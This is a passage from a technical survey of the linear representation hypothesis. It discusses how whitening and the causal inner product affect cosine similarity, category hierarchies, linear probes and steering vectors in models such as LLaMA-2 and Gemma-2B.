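To deal with this indeterminacy, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, as a general rule, anyone making a claim about a model's vectors should state which changes of coordinates merely redescribe the model, and that the claim should hold under all of them. They classify common measurements by the range of coordinate changes that leave each one unchanged. They don't include whitened cosine, IsoScore, the partition score or coordinate shares, but these can be classified by the same reasoning, as follows.

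| Measurement | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Rank of a set of vectors, whether one subspace contains another | any invertible matrix |
| Whitened cosine, if the covariance changes with the vectors | any invertible matrix |
| Ordinary cosine of two directions, leading principal components, effective rank, IsoScore | rotations and uniform scaling |
| Norms, distances, strength of a steering vector, partition score | rotations |
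| One coordinate's share of a cosine | reordering or flipping the axes, and uniform scaling |

Yao and colleagues also distinguish between probes and displacements, which are differences between activations. A change of coordinates that multiplies activations by a matrix B also multiplies displacements by B. A probe must be multiplied by B⁻ᵀ to keep its dot product with the activations the same. Steering vectors are displacements, while unembedding differences act as probes on context vectors. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, so it is easy to compute a cosine between a probe and a displacement, but its value depends on the coordinates.

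They prove that converting probes into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates requires some extra structure, such as an inner product. The causal inner product provides this structure, and Cov(γ)⁻¹ does the conversion. They think Park and colleagues have made explicit an assumption that other work leaves hidden, and that the remaining dispute is about which inner product to use.

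Training a probe can also make the result depend on the choice of coordinates. Logistic regression usually penalises the squared length of the probe, and only rotations leave this penalty unchanged. Two researchers who train a regularised probe on the same activations, in coordinates that differ by more than a rotation, would therefore get different classifiers. A difference of averages avoids this problem because it transforms in the same way as the activations.

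One objection is that training produces one particular set of vectors, so their angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but hold that these facts describe the stored parameters, not the function the model computes. To claim more, a researcher would have to show that the angles are stable across training runs. Training does seem to favour some coordinates over others. The ordinary dot product works fairly well for LLaMA-2, and Park and colleagues suggest that its initialisation or an implicit effect of training favours unembedding vectors with nearly isotropic covariance.

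### What the final normalisation allows

A real network constrains its context vectors, which the argument for indeterminacy treats as free to take any values. In LLaMA-2, the final normalisation rescales the running total to a vector z of fixed length √d, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so that λⱼ = gⱼzⱼ. The vectors z lie on a sphere, so the context vectors lie on an ellipsoid whose axes are the coordinate axes. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that a model's token scores lie on an ellipsoid for the same reason. Most matrices A⁻ᵀ would tilt the ellipsoid of context vectors, which the gains can't do, so the network can't realise every A.

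The network can still make every change that affects the angles between raw unembedding vectors. Any matrix A is a rotation, then a stretch along the coordinate axes, then another rotation. The last rotation changes no angles. The network can absorb the first by rotating the running total in every layer and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it, because its normalisation divides by a length, which rotation doesn't change. It can absorb the stretch in the gains, since multiplying one coordinate of every unembedding vector by 3 and dividing the gain for that coordinate by 3 leaves all scores the same. For the matrix A that turned model 1 into model 2, a suitable rotation and gains of 0.62 and 1.62 in place of 1 and 1 would produce the same cosine of 0.71 between gender and language.

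This works in untied models. In a tied model, stretching the unembedding vectors would also stretch the input vectors and change what the first layer receives, so the unembedding can't be changed as freely. Park and colleagues suggest that the ordinary dot product does worse in Gemma-2B, a tied model, for a related reason, the position of the origin.

The constraint can also reduce the indeterminacy. One can move the gains into the unembedding vectors by defining u(y) = g ⊙ γ(y), where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The score is then zᵀu(y), and z has a fixed length. A stretch would change the lengths of the vectors z, so only rotations and reflections remain. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this to recover a model's unembedding matrix from its outputs up to a rotation or reflection, provided that the vectors z are not confined to a smaller subspace. The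 method requires solving a system of around d² equations, which is prohibitive for large models, but it worked on the small Pythia-14M.

Given the architecture, the model's predictions therefore determine the ordinary cosine between folded vectors u, but not the cosine between raw vectors γ. Folding with gains of 3 and 1, for example, turns the unembedding differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. Folding does not change the whitened cosine, because the gains are another invertible matrix.

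Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, requires one more step. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the folded vectors as u(y) = P(g ⊙ γ(y)), where P subtracts the average of the coordinates. The learned shift adds a fixed number to each token's score. Because of P, the folded vectors have no variance along (1, 1, …, 1), so their covariance matrix has no inverse, and one has to leave out that direction before whitening.

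Indeterminacy is a good reason to distrust cosines between raw unembedding vectors, but it doesn't by itself favour Cov(γ)⁻¹, because the ordinary dot product between folded vectors solves the same problem. The case for the causal inner product depends on the claim that separable concepts should be orthogonal and have uncorrelated scores.

### Intermediate layers

Park and colleagues' proofs cover only the context vector, but most work on probes and steering concerns earlier layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that using these results to justify claims about those layers goes beyond what the theory establishes.

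The indeterminacy is also different there. Every block in a LLaMA-type model normalises the running total before using it, so stretching the total along one direction would change the length by which each block divides, and no fixed adjustment to the weights could undo this for all texts. Rotations and uniform scaling remain possible, but they leave cosines unchanged. The ordinary cosine between two intermediate activations is therefore not arbitrary in the way that the cosine between two raw unembedding vectors is, although rogue dimensions and massive activations can still dominate it.

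Inside an attention block, the coordinates can again be changed freely. In plain dot-product attention, multiplying all queries by any invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every attention weight unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between keys are not properties of the model. They point to a method that saves memory by discarding stored tokens whose keys have high cosine similarity. This method could discard different tokens in two versions of the same model with different key coordinates. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, restricts the freedom to scaling and rotating each pair of coordinates separately, but this can still change the cosines between keys.

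Extending the unembedding covariance to earlier layers would require a readout vector for each token at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* constructs such vectors by adding a small perturbation at every position of a layer and averaging its effect on the token's score over many texts. The covariance of these vectors over the vocabulary could replace Cov(γ) at that layer. However, it would describe only the effects of small perturbations, and steering vectors are often large enough to change the text completely.

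## What whitening changes in claims about similar and orthogonal concepts

Park and colleagues tested the estimated causal inner product on 27 concepts, ranging from verb endings to translations. They computed the ordinary and whitened cosines for all 351 pairs of concept directions in LLaMA-2-7B and in Gemma-2B. If the theory holds, causally separable concepts should have whitened cosines near 0.

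### The same concepts in two models

Whitening changes relatively little in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most pairs of separable concepts are nearly orthogonal even under the ordinary dot product, although the whitened cosine still does better.

The vector from a frequent word to a rarer synonym, such as "bad" to "terrible", has a high ordinary cosine with the vectors for many concepts unrelated to frequency. Whitening makes these cosines much smaller. A likely reason is that training creates a high-variance direction between common and rare tokens. Many word pairs also happen to go from a common word to a rarer one. For example, suppose the first of three coordinates tracks frequency and has variance 100, while the other two have variance 1. Let the frequency concept be (10, 1, 0) and the gender concept (3, 0, 1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.94. Whitening divides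 the first coordinate by 10, which gives (1, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.20.

Whitening can also raise a cosine. The change from English to French has a low ordinary cosine with the other three language changes. Its whitened cosine is high with French to German and French to Spanish, and near 0 with German to Spanish, which doesn't involve French. Park and colleagues consider this pattern the sensible one. Suppose the four languages were orthogonal vectors of length 1. Then "French minus English" and "German minus French" would contain French with opposite signs, and their cosine would be −0.5 (the plots show absolute values). If the English vector were five times as long, the cosine would be only −0.14. Whitening would shrink the English vector and return the cosine to −0.5.

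The whitened cosines also form blocks, in which the ten concepts that involve verbs resemble one another and so do the language changes. The change from lower to upper case has a noticeable cosine with every language change except French to Spanish, which Park and colleagues attribute to different rules for capital letters. In their word lists, going from "ami" to "Freund" adds a capital and going from "April" to "avril" removes one, but "année" and "año" both start with a small letter.

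In Gemma-2B, cosines follow meaning only after whitening. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin matters in a tied model, but this can't be the whole explanation, because moving the origin doesn't change any concept direction. Tying could still matter by changing the variances, since the same vectors must also work as inputs to the first layer.

### Orthogonality between a category and its parts

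The sharpest dispute about whitened cosines concerns categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite and so no word pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the method to these categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They whitened the unembedding vectors and looked for a vector for each category that has the same dot product with every token in the category and a dot product of 0 with every other token. If the dot products within a category differed, pushing the model towards animals would also favor some animals over others, such as "dog" over "cat".

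In a hierarchy of concepts, adding the animal vector to a context vector should therefore make animals more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. The animal vector should then be orthogonal to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors, and to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors.

In the theory, the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors is orthogonal to "animal", but "mammal" itself is not. For example, let the vectors for animal, mammal and bird be (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to animal, but mammal and animal have a cosine of 0.71. Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain the animal vector.

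To test this, Park and colleagues took categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words into a hierarchy. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's words lie close together and far from other words. For the nouns, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0, as predicted. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

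### The same picture from invented categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces this orthogonality by default. They reran the published code on inputs that should not have produced orthogonality.

They first used lists of emotion words for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Joy and sadness are opposites, so the joy words should have negative values along the sadness direction, but in the plot they spread around 0. They then invented five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The results looked similar for these categories, and also for animal words when a random, untrained matrix replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors.

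They raise the same objection to another claim in the hierarchy paper, that the vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile form the corners of a simplex, a shape that generalises the triangle. The vectors for nonsense categories also form a simplex, because a few vectors in thousands of dimensions almost never lie in the same plane or line. Park replied on the forum LessWrong that the contribution was to give each vector a definite length, and that the shape follows from this. In theory the tokens should also cluster at the corners, though Park grants that they are somewhat dispersed in practice.

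The emotion-word plots are weaker evidence than they look. A commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* asked what the original animal and mammal plot could have shown. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so the mammal words help define both directions and must have positive values on both axes. The commenter also noted that the code seems to subtract the animal component from the mammal vector before drawing the vertical axis, which makes the axes perpendicular regardless of the data. The same doubt applies to the nonsense plots, because they use the same procedure.

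Park also objected that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a joy vector. Vectors for both emotions, computed from the critics' own word lists, had a cosine of 0.22. The two emotions are therefore neither orthogonal nor opposite, and the theory predicts a positive value for two categories with a common parent. The cosine between the sadness vector and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so moving along that difference raises sadness and moving the opposite way lowers it. This answers Golechha and colleagues' worry that whitening makes it impossible to steer in both directions.

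The nonsense categories and the untrained matrix remain a problem for any argument based on near-zero cosines. The problem's severity depends on how much orthogonality whitening guarantees.

### The chance level after whitening

Let Γ be the table of centred unembedding vectors, with V rows for the tokens and d columns for the coordinates. Its covariance is Cov(γ) = ΓᵀΓ/V, and whitening turns the table into G = ΓCov(γ)^(−1/2). The dot products between all pairs of whitened tokens are then

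GGᵀ = ΓCov(γ)⁻¹Γᵀ = VΓ(ΓᵀΓ)⁻¹Γᵀ = VP.

The matrix P = Γ(ΓᵀΓ)⁻¹Γᵀ is a projection (P² = P) of rank d, so its diagonal entries sum to d, as do the squares of all its entries.

The diagonal entry for a token is its leverage, which equals the squared length of the whitened vector divided by V. Suppose all tokens have equal leverage, d/V. The squared diagonal entries add up to V(d/V)² = d²/V, which leaves

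d − d²/V = d(1 − d/V)

for the V(V − 1) entries off the diagonal. A cosine is an entry of P divided by d/V, so the average squared cosine between two different tokens is

(1 − d/V)/d × V/(V − 1).

For a large vocabulary the last factor is almost 1, and the typical size of a cosine is √((1 − d/V)/d).

| Model | d | V | Typical whitened cosine | 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
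| Gemma-2B | 2,048 | 256,000 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

For the four-token vocabulary from the previous section, d = 2 and V = 4, so the formula gives an average squared cosine of 1/3. After whitening, "king" has a cosine of 0 with "queen" and "roi" and −1 with "reine", so its squared cosines are 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3.

The derivation uses no information about the words, so a trained embedding table, a random one and one with its rows in the wrong order all give the same number. The formula reaches 0 when d = V, the case Golechha and colleagues use to explain the effect, where whitening can make every token exactly orthogonal to every other. Real tokens do not all have equal leverage, so the typical cosine will differ somewhat from the tabulated value. Without assuming equal leverage, the root-mean-square whitened dot product over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself,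 is exactly √d.

Whitening thus fixes the average over tokens but not which pairs have large cosines. LLaMA-2 has about 512 million token pairs. If 100,000 of them had a cosine of 0.5, the typical cosine of the others would need to fall only from 0.0146 to 0.0128. Related words can therefore still stand out, but nothing in the random table would make "mammal" words stand out together. This makes near-orthogonality between separable concepts weak evidence for the theory, while similarity between particular concepts can be strong evidence.

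By the same reasoning, the chance level for the ordinary cosine between centred vectors is about 1/√k, where k is the effective rank from the second section. If Gemma-2B's table had an effective rank of 100, unrelated words would typically have an ordinary cosine of magnitude 0.1, and whitening would lower this to 0.022 whatever the words meant. This effect may account for some of Gemma's improvement. It would also explain why whitening does less in LLaMA-2, whose unembedding covariance Park and colleagues suspect is already nearly isotropic. A fair comparison of the two inner products would divide each cosine by the chance level for its inner product.

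Whitening also gives tokens a variance of 1 along any direction of length 1, so the difference between two random tokens has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.4 along any concept direction. In their first paper, Park and colleagues computed each concept direction without one of its word pairs, measured how far the left-out pair extended along it, and compared the result with the differences of 100,000 random pairs. Because of whitening, the random pairs have about the same spread for every concept. The left-out pairs clearly exceeded them for almost every concept, which whitening cannot produce by itself.

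In one experiment in the hierarchy paper, Park and colleagues added a vector of length 1, pointing from plants to animals, to the context vectors. The log-odds of an animal token over a plant token rose by 5.1 on average, far outside what random tokens would give. The log-odds of a reptile over a mammal changed by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2 over token pairs. Random tokens would give about the same result, so it fits the theory but would also fit a direction that had nothing to do with reptiles or mammals.

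### Controls that share words

After the criticism, Park agreed that the original hierarchy experiments had too few baselines. The revised paper, published at ICLR 2025, includes several, and simple arithmetic helps interpret them.

When one control replaces the true parent with a random category, the cosine between that category's vector and the child-minus-category difference is far from 0. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that high dimension alone does not explain their result, but the cosine would be far from 0 for any unrelated vectors. If c and p are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine of c − p with p is −1/√2 ≈ −0.71, because subtracting p puts p into the difference. The control does show that a child's vector contains its true parent's vector at nearly full strength and does not contain a random category's vector in the same way, but it doesn't show that meaning is the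 reason.

Another possible reason for the orthogonality is that every word in the child category is also in the parent category. Park and colleagues tested this by shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector of "sandwich", and found that the orthogonality remained.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose all whitened tokens are exactly orthogonal and equally long. The vector for a category is then the average of its tokens. For the six tokens a to f, with an invented category containing a, b and c and an invented subcategory containing only a, the two vectors are

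parent = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and child = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The difference is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the parent is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The same cancellation happens for any subset of any set. Golechha and colleagues use a similar example, with categories called "bleggs" and "rubes".

In the most informative control, Park and colleagues reduced this overlap by estimating each category's vector from an independently chosen 70% of its words, so that some of the child's words were missing from the parent's sample. The cosine stayed near 0 with the original vectors but moved away from 0 with shuffled vectors. They point out that a cosine of −0.2 is large in such a high-dimensional space.

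The extreme case accounts for that number as well. About 30% of the words used for the child are now missing from the parent's sample. If the parent category has r times as many words as the child, the expected cosine is

−0.3/√(r − 0.4),

which is −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.16 for r = 4. In the original vectors, the missing words make little difference because the words of a real category share a component, and any 70% of them are enough to find it. A separate test agrees. Words that Park and colleagues had left out when estimating a category's vector had nearly the expected dot product with it, and after shuffling they had a dot product near 0.

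This evidence supports the existence of category vectors better than it supports exact orthogonality. If category vectors are plain averages and the children together make up the parent without overlap, the dot products of the parent with each child-minus-parent difference, weighted by the children's sizes, add up to 0. Orthogonality therefore holds on average whatever the vectors are, but wide scatter of individual categories around 0 could count against the theory.

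Sibling categories such as mammals and birds have no words in common, yet their vectors are similar in Gemma-2B. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosines follow the distances in WordNet. After shuffling, only categories that contain one another stay similar, and siblings become nearly orthogonal. Neither whitening nor set inclusion would produce the original pattern.

Shared words also complicate the blocks among the 27 concepts. The list for "accept" to "accepts" has 32 pairs and the list for "accept" to "accepted" has 47. In a random table, two concept directions built from n₁ and n₂ pairs that share m starting words have an expected cosine of about

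m / (2√(n₁n₂)).

If all 32 base verbs appear in both lists, this is 0.41, nearly 30 times the chance level, without any training. The lists also share words in different positions. For example, "adding" is a starting word in one and an end word in another. Some of the similarity in the verb block therefore comes from shared words, and the same may be true of the language block wherever two lists use the same French words. The cosine between capital letters and the language changes is better evidence, provided that the lists do not overlap. Computing the directions from separate sets of words would show how much of the similarity in each block remains.

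### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Even if the hierarchical pattern is real, Park and colleagues' interpretation of it might be wrong. They derived it from what a good steering vector should do, but Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar pattern from how often words appear near each other in text.

Their starting point is that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, after allowing for how common each word is. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". They found that the average strength of co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. The dot products of word2vec vectors approximately encode co-occurrence, so this decay determines the geometry of the vectors.

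In a tree where every word splits into two narrower ones, the main directions of variation provably appear in order from coarse to fine. In a small tree of organisms, all words have the same sign along the leading direction. The next direction separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

They then compared these predictions with real vectors on trees of 15 words from WordNet. For each tree, they measured how much the leading directions in the data overlapped with the predicted ones, and repeated this after shuffling the words. Word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors both matched the theory much better than the shuffled versions. The result was similar with and without whitening.

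This weakens the objection that the geometry is only a product of whitening and high dimension, because shuffling preserves both and the geometry appears without whitening. It is consistent with the failure of ordinary cosines in Gemma-2B. The 27-concept comparison tests whether unrelated concepts are orthogonal, and a shared high-variance direction can make them non-orthogonal. Nava and Wyart study how a set of related words divides, and a component shared by all of them would mostly add to the leading direction, which already has the same sign for every word.

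Nava and Wyart also ran Park and colleagues' parent and child test, with 70% samples, on vectors built directly from the fitted decay, without a language model. The child-minus-parent differences were close to orthogonal to the parents, though not exactly so even without noise. Near-orthogonality therefore doesn't show that a model has learned separate controls for "animal" and "bird". It would appear in any vectors that record which words occur together, and the model may or may not use it.

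The account covers only nouns that are single tokens with one meaning, and the proofs concern word2vec, so the match in Gemma is an empirical finding. None of these tests include names that span several tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies such cases, for example Babe Ruth as a baseball player, using a different method on intermediate layers.

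### A test for similarity claims

The disputes above suggest four controls for any claim that two concepts are similar or orthogonal under the whitened cosine.

| Control | What to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random word sets | Replace each concept's words with random tokens, keeping the number of pairs and every overlap between lists | Whether chance and shared words give the same cosine |
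| Shuffled pairs | Reverse the order of the two words in a random half of the pairs | Whether the result depends on the concept or only on the words in the list |
| Untrained matrix | Reassign the unembedding vectors among the tokens, or draw a random table and whiten it | Whether whitening and dimension give the same cosine |
| Held-out pairs | Compute the direction from some pairs and test it on others | Whether the direction generalises to new words |

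Shuffling which words are paired, such as matching "king" with "woman" and "man" with "queen", doesn't change the average difference, because it equals the average of the second words minus the average of the first. Reversing the order of the words within some pairs does change the direction, but small sets of pairs allow few distinct reversals. The 11 gender pairs allow 1,024 distinct versions, while the four pairs for pronouns and possessives ("he" to "his") allow only 8, too few for a convincing comparison.

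Among the untrained tables, the stricter choice is to reassign the real vectors to different words. This keeps their lengths and covariance, including any high-variance directions, and removes only the link between vectors and words. A random table also loses the lengths and covariance.

Held-out pairs matter most for claims of orthogonality, because noise makes directions look orthogonal. In LLaMA-2, a whitened token has a typical length of √4,096 = 64, and the difference between two unrelated tokens has a length of about 90. Suppose a concept adds a consistent shift of length 10 to each pair, and the rest of each pair's difference is as random as the difference between unrelated tokens. Averaging 32 pairs leaves noise of length 90/√32 ≈ 16, so the estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.53 with the true one. Two concepts whose true cosine is 0.5 would then have a measured cosine of about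 0.5 × 0.53² = 0.14. Well-matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" should have less noise, because they share much of their meaning.

One can estimate the loss by splitting each concept's pairs into two halves and computing the cosine h between the halves' directions. The reliability of the full direction is then about 2h/(1 + h). In this example, h is 0.16 and the reliability is 0.28 for both concepts. Dividing the measured cosine by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives 0.14/0.28 = 0.5, the true value. If h is near the chance level, the pairs don't determine a direction, and a cosine near 0 with another concept is not evidence that the two are orthogonal.

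## What whitening changes for probes and steering vectors

Whitening has no effect on some probes and a large effect on others. Its effect on a steering vector depends on the choice of covariance matrix and on whether the vector came from a probe or from a difference between activations.

### Probes that whitening leaves alone

A linear probe gives an activation x the score wᵀx + b. Suppose an invertible matrix B turns every activation x into x′ = Bx. For any weights w, the new weights w′ = B⁻ᵀw then give

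w′ᵀx′ = wᵀB⁻¹Bx = wᵀx.

For every linear classifier on the original embeddings, there is one on the whitened embeddings that gives every text the same score. Unregularised logistic regression minimises a loss that depends only on these scores, so its predictions stay the same. Centring changes only the constant b.

Whitening can't fix a failed probe of this kind. Lee and colleagues describe a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but reached 99% at telling "my" stones from "your" stones. The improvement came from changing the property being probed, and no linear map of the activations could have produced it for an unregularised probe.

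The proof assumes that a single best classifier exists. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate almost any 600 texts perfectly, however they are labelled, and the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. Many classifiers fit equally well, and which one training finds depends on the algorithm. Gradient descent tends towards the one with the widest margin between the classes. Whitening changes distances, including margins, so it can change which classifier gradient descent finds.

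A penalty on the squared length of w also breaks the invariance (see the section on the causal inner product) and favours high-variance directions. Suppose two coordinates are equally informative, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 1. To give them equal influence on the score, the probe needs weights of 0.1 and 1, which add 0.01 and 1 to the penalty. The penalised probe will therefore rely mostly on the first coordinate. After whitening, equal influence adds the same penalty for both coordinates.

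As with cosine similarity, whether whitening helps depends on whether the low-variance directions hold signal or noise. Exact whitening is invertible, so it cannot remove linear information. The drops in accuracy that Forooghi and colleagues found after whitening must therefore have another cause, such as a regularization penalty or errors in the estimated covariance.

### Difference of means and discriminant analysis

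The simplest probe uses the difference between two class averages, δ, as its weights. Whitening changes this probe even with unlimited data. Whitened activations are Σ^(−1/2)x, up to a constant, and the difference of their averages is Σ^(−1/2)δ. The score is the dot product of the two,

(Σ^(−1/2)δ)ᵀΣ^(−1/2)x = δᵀΣ⁻¹x,

so the whitened probe is equivalent to a probe on the raw activations with weights Σ⁻¹δ. This is linear discriminant analysis. If both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ, it is the most accurate classifier possible.

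Take Σ = diag(100, 1), which means variances of 100 and 1 and no correlation, and δ = (6, 1). If the threshold lies halfway between the class averages and both classes are equally common, a probe with weights w has accuracy

Φ( wᵀδ / (2√(wᵀΣw)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For w = δ, this is Φ(37/(2 × 60.0)) = Φ(0.31). For w = Σ⁻¹δ = (0.06, 1), it is Φ(1.36/(2 × 1.17)) = Φ(0.58).

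| Probe | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate alone | (1, 0) | 61.8% |
| Difference of means | (6, 1) | 62.1% |
| Second coordinate alone | (0, 1) | 69.1% |
| Discriminant analysis | (0.06, 1) | 72.0% |

The difference-of-means probe puts six times as much weight on the first coordinate as on the second because the class averages differ more there. But the classes also overlap far more along the first coordinate, so the probe does barely better than that coordinate alone and worse than the second alone.

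In this example, Σ is the covariance within each class. Whitening usually uses the covariance of all the activations, which also includes the gap between the classes. For two equally common classes, this covariance is Σ + δδᵀ/4, and its inverse times δ is (0.045, 0.75). That is a multiple of (0.06, 1), so the predictions are the same.

Estimation error can cancel the gain from whitening. When the covariance is estimated from N samples in d dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that the quantity inside Φ shrinks by a factor of about √(1 − d/N), even if δ is known exactly. For example, a probe in 4,096 dimensions that would reach 72% accuracy with the true covariance would reach about 70% with 20,000 samples and 60% with 5,000. With 5,000 samples, the plain difference of means would do better, at 62%.

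### Orthogonal probes with correlated scores

Two probes with weights a and b give each text two scores. The correlation of these scores over a corpus is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

which is a cosine weighted by the activation covariance. It equals the ordinary cosine of the probes' weights after whitening. The cosine of the raw weights leaves out Σ and can be far off in either direction. With the same Σ = diag(100, 1):

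| Weights | Cosine of weights | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | 0.98 | 0 |

The probes in the first row are orthogonal, but both depend mostly on the first coordinate, so they rank texts almost identically. The probes in the second row have nearly parallel weights, but their scores are uncorrelated because their small disagreement is on the coordinate with 100 times the variance, where it exactly cancels their agreement. These examples make it less surprising that Ying and colleagues found that the cosine between probes sometimes explains as little as 6% of the variation in transfer.

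The weighted cosine of two random directions is typically about 1/√k, where k is the effective rank of the activations. If k is 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions, the scores of two unrelated probes will often have a correlation of 0.1, although the ordinary cosine of their weights would be about 0.01. In that case, a correlation of 0.1 is not evidence that the probes share a concept.

A high correlation between two probes doesn't show that they detect the same thing, because the concepts themselves may be correlated in the corpus, as French and maleness are in the first section's example.

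### Concept directions as probes

Park and colleagues tested whether a concept direction taken from the unembedding vectors also works as a probe on context vectors. They computed the French-to-Spanish direction from 35 pairs of translated words, then ran LLaMA-2-7B on 218 French and 214 Spanish Wikipedia passages that were not translations of each other. Each passage stopped just before a word from a bilingual dictionary, such as "musique" or "música".

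The dot product with the French-to-Spanish direction was generally negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones. The male-to-female direction did not separate the two languages. Park and colleagues repeated the test with all 27 concepts, both on these passages and on English and French passages.

Up to scale, a passage's score along the French-to-Spanish direction is the average, over the 35 pairs, of the log-odds of the Spanish word against its French translation. The test confirms that in a French passage the model generally gives French words higher probability than their Spanish counterparts, as any competent model must. It's a useful check that one averaged direction can summarise the difference, but it doesn't support the causal inner product, which only sets the length of the direction and so cannot change the sign of any score.

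### From "king" to "queen"

The causal inner product matters when the same direction has to steer. The map from a concept direction γ̄ to a steering vector, which the section on the causal inner product derived, is

λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄.

Among all changes to the context vector that raise the concept's score by a fixed amount, a multiple of λ̄ also has the least effect on the scores of the vocabulary as a whole, measured by the variance of the score changes. Suppose the unembedding variances are 100 and 1 and γ̄ is (6, 1). Adding γ̄/37 raises the concept's score by 1 and changes the tokens' scores with a standard deviation of 1.62. The multiple of λ̄ that raises the concept's score by the same amount is (0.044, 0.735), and it changes the tokens' scores with a standard deviation of 0.86.

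Park and colleagues tested the map in LLaMA-2-7B. They had ChatGPT-4 write short texts that should continue with "king", such as "Long live the" and "He wore a crown, signifying he was the", and kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA's top prediction. They then added αλ̄ to each context vector, raising the strength α from 0 to 0.4, and tracked the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king".

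The male-to-female vector raised the first and left the second nearly unchanged. The lowercase-to-uppercase vector raised the second but not the first. The French-to-Spanish vector, which should affect neither, had little effect on either.

The 15 texts are weaker evidence than 15 independent tests would be. Log-odds are linear in the context vector, so adding a given vector changes them by the same amount in every text. The result for one steering vector therefore depends only on two estimated causal inner products, those of the concept direction with "queen" minus "king" and with "King" minus "king". The whitened cosines in the previous section are based on the same inner product, which is measured here on single word pairs.

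The most likely next words are more informative, because they depend on every token in the vocabulary. After "Long live the", the top word changed from "king" to "Queen" at strength 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. At 0.4, "king" was no longer in the top five, which were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "her" at 0.2 and "woman" at 0.3 and 0.4, with "queen" second. "Her" doesn't fit the sentence, so the vector seems to push towards feminine words in general as well as the feminine counterpart of "king".

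Park and colleagues did not report the same experiment with the raw direction γ̄ in place of λ̄. Steering with γ̄ would also have raised "queen" over "king", since its dot product with the difference between their unembedding vectors is presumably positive. The side effects might have been similar, because most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly orthogonal even without whitening. The experiment therefore shows that the whitened vector works in this model, but not that whitening was necessary.

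### Steering with the context's own probabilities

In their later paper on softmax, Park and colleagues criticise this kind of test because it measures log-odds, which can stay constant while probabilities change a great deal. In the first section's toy model, the context vector (2, −1) gives "king", "queen" and "table" probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.013. Adding three times the direction from "king" to "queen", which is (0, 1), gives (2, 2) and probabilities of 0.12, 0.88 and 0.002. The log-odds of "table" against "king" stay at −4, but the probability of "table" falls by more than four fifths.

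They argue that one should not add a probe to a context vector, because a probe is not a displacement. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe's direction to the expected unembedding vector,

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y), summed over all tokens y,

and then finds the context vector that produces the new expectation. In the toy model, the expected vector starts at (0.97, 0.27). Moving it along (0, 1) leaves its first coordinate at 0.97, and that coordinate equals 1 minus twice the probability of "table". The probability of "table" therefore stays at 0.013 while "queen" takes over from "king". The context vector that gives "queen" the same odds against "king" as before is (1.09, 2) instead of (2, 2).

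Park and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Among all context vectors with the same probe score, dual steering finds the one whose predictions are closest to the original ones by KL divergence. If each prediction splits cleanly into the concept and everything else, this vector also changes everything else as little as possible.

In practice, they take many small steps Δλ, each of which solves

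Cov_λ(γ) Δλ = εβ,

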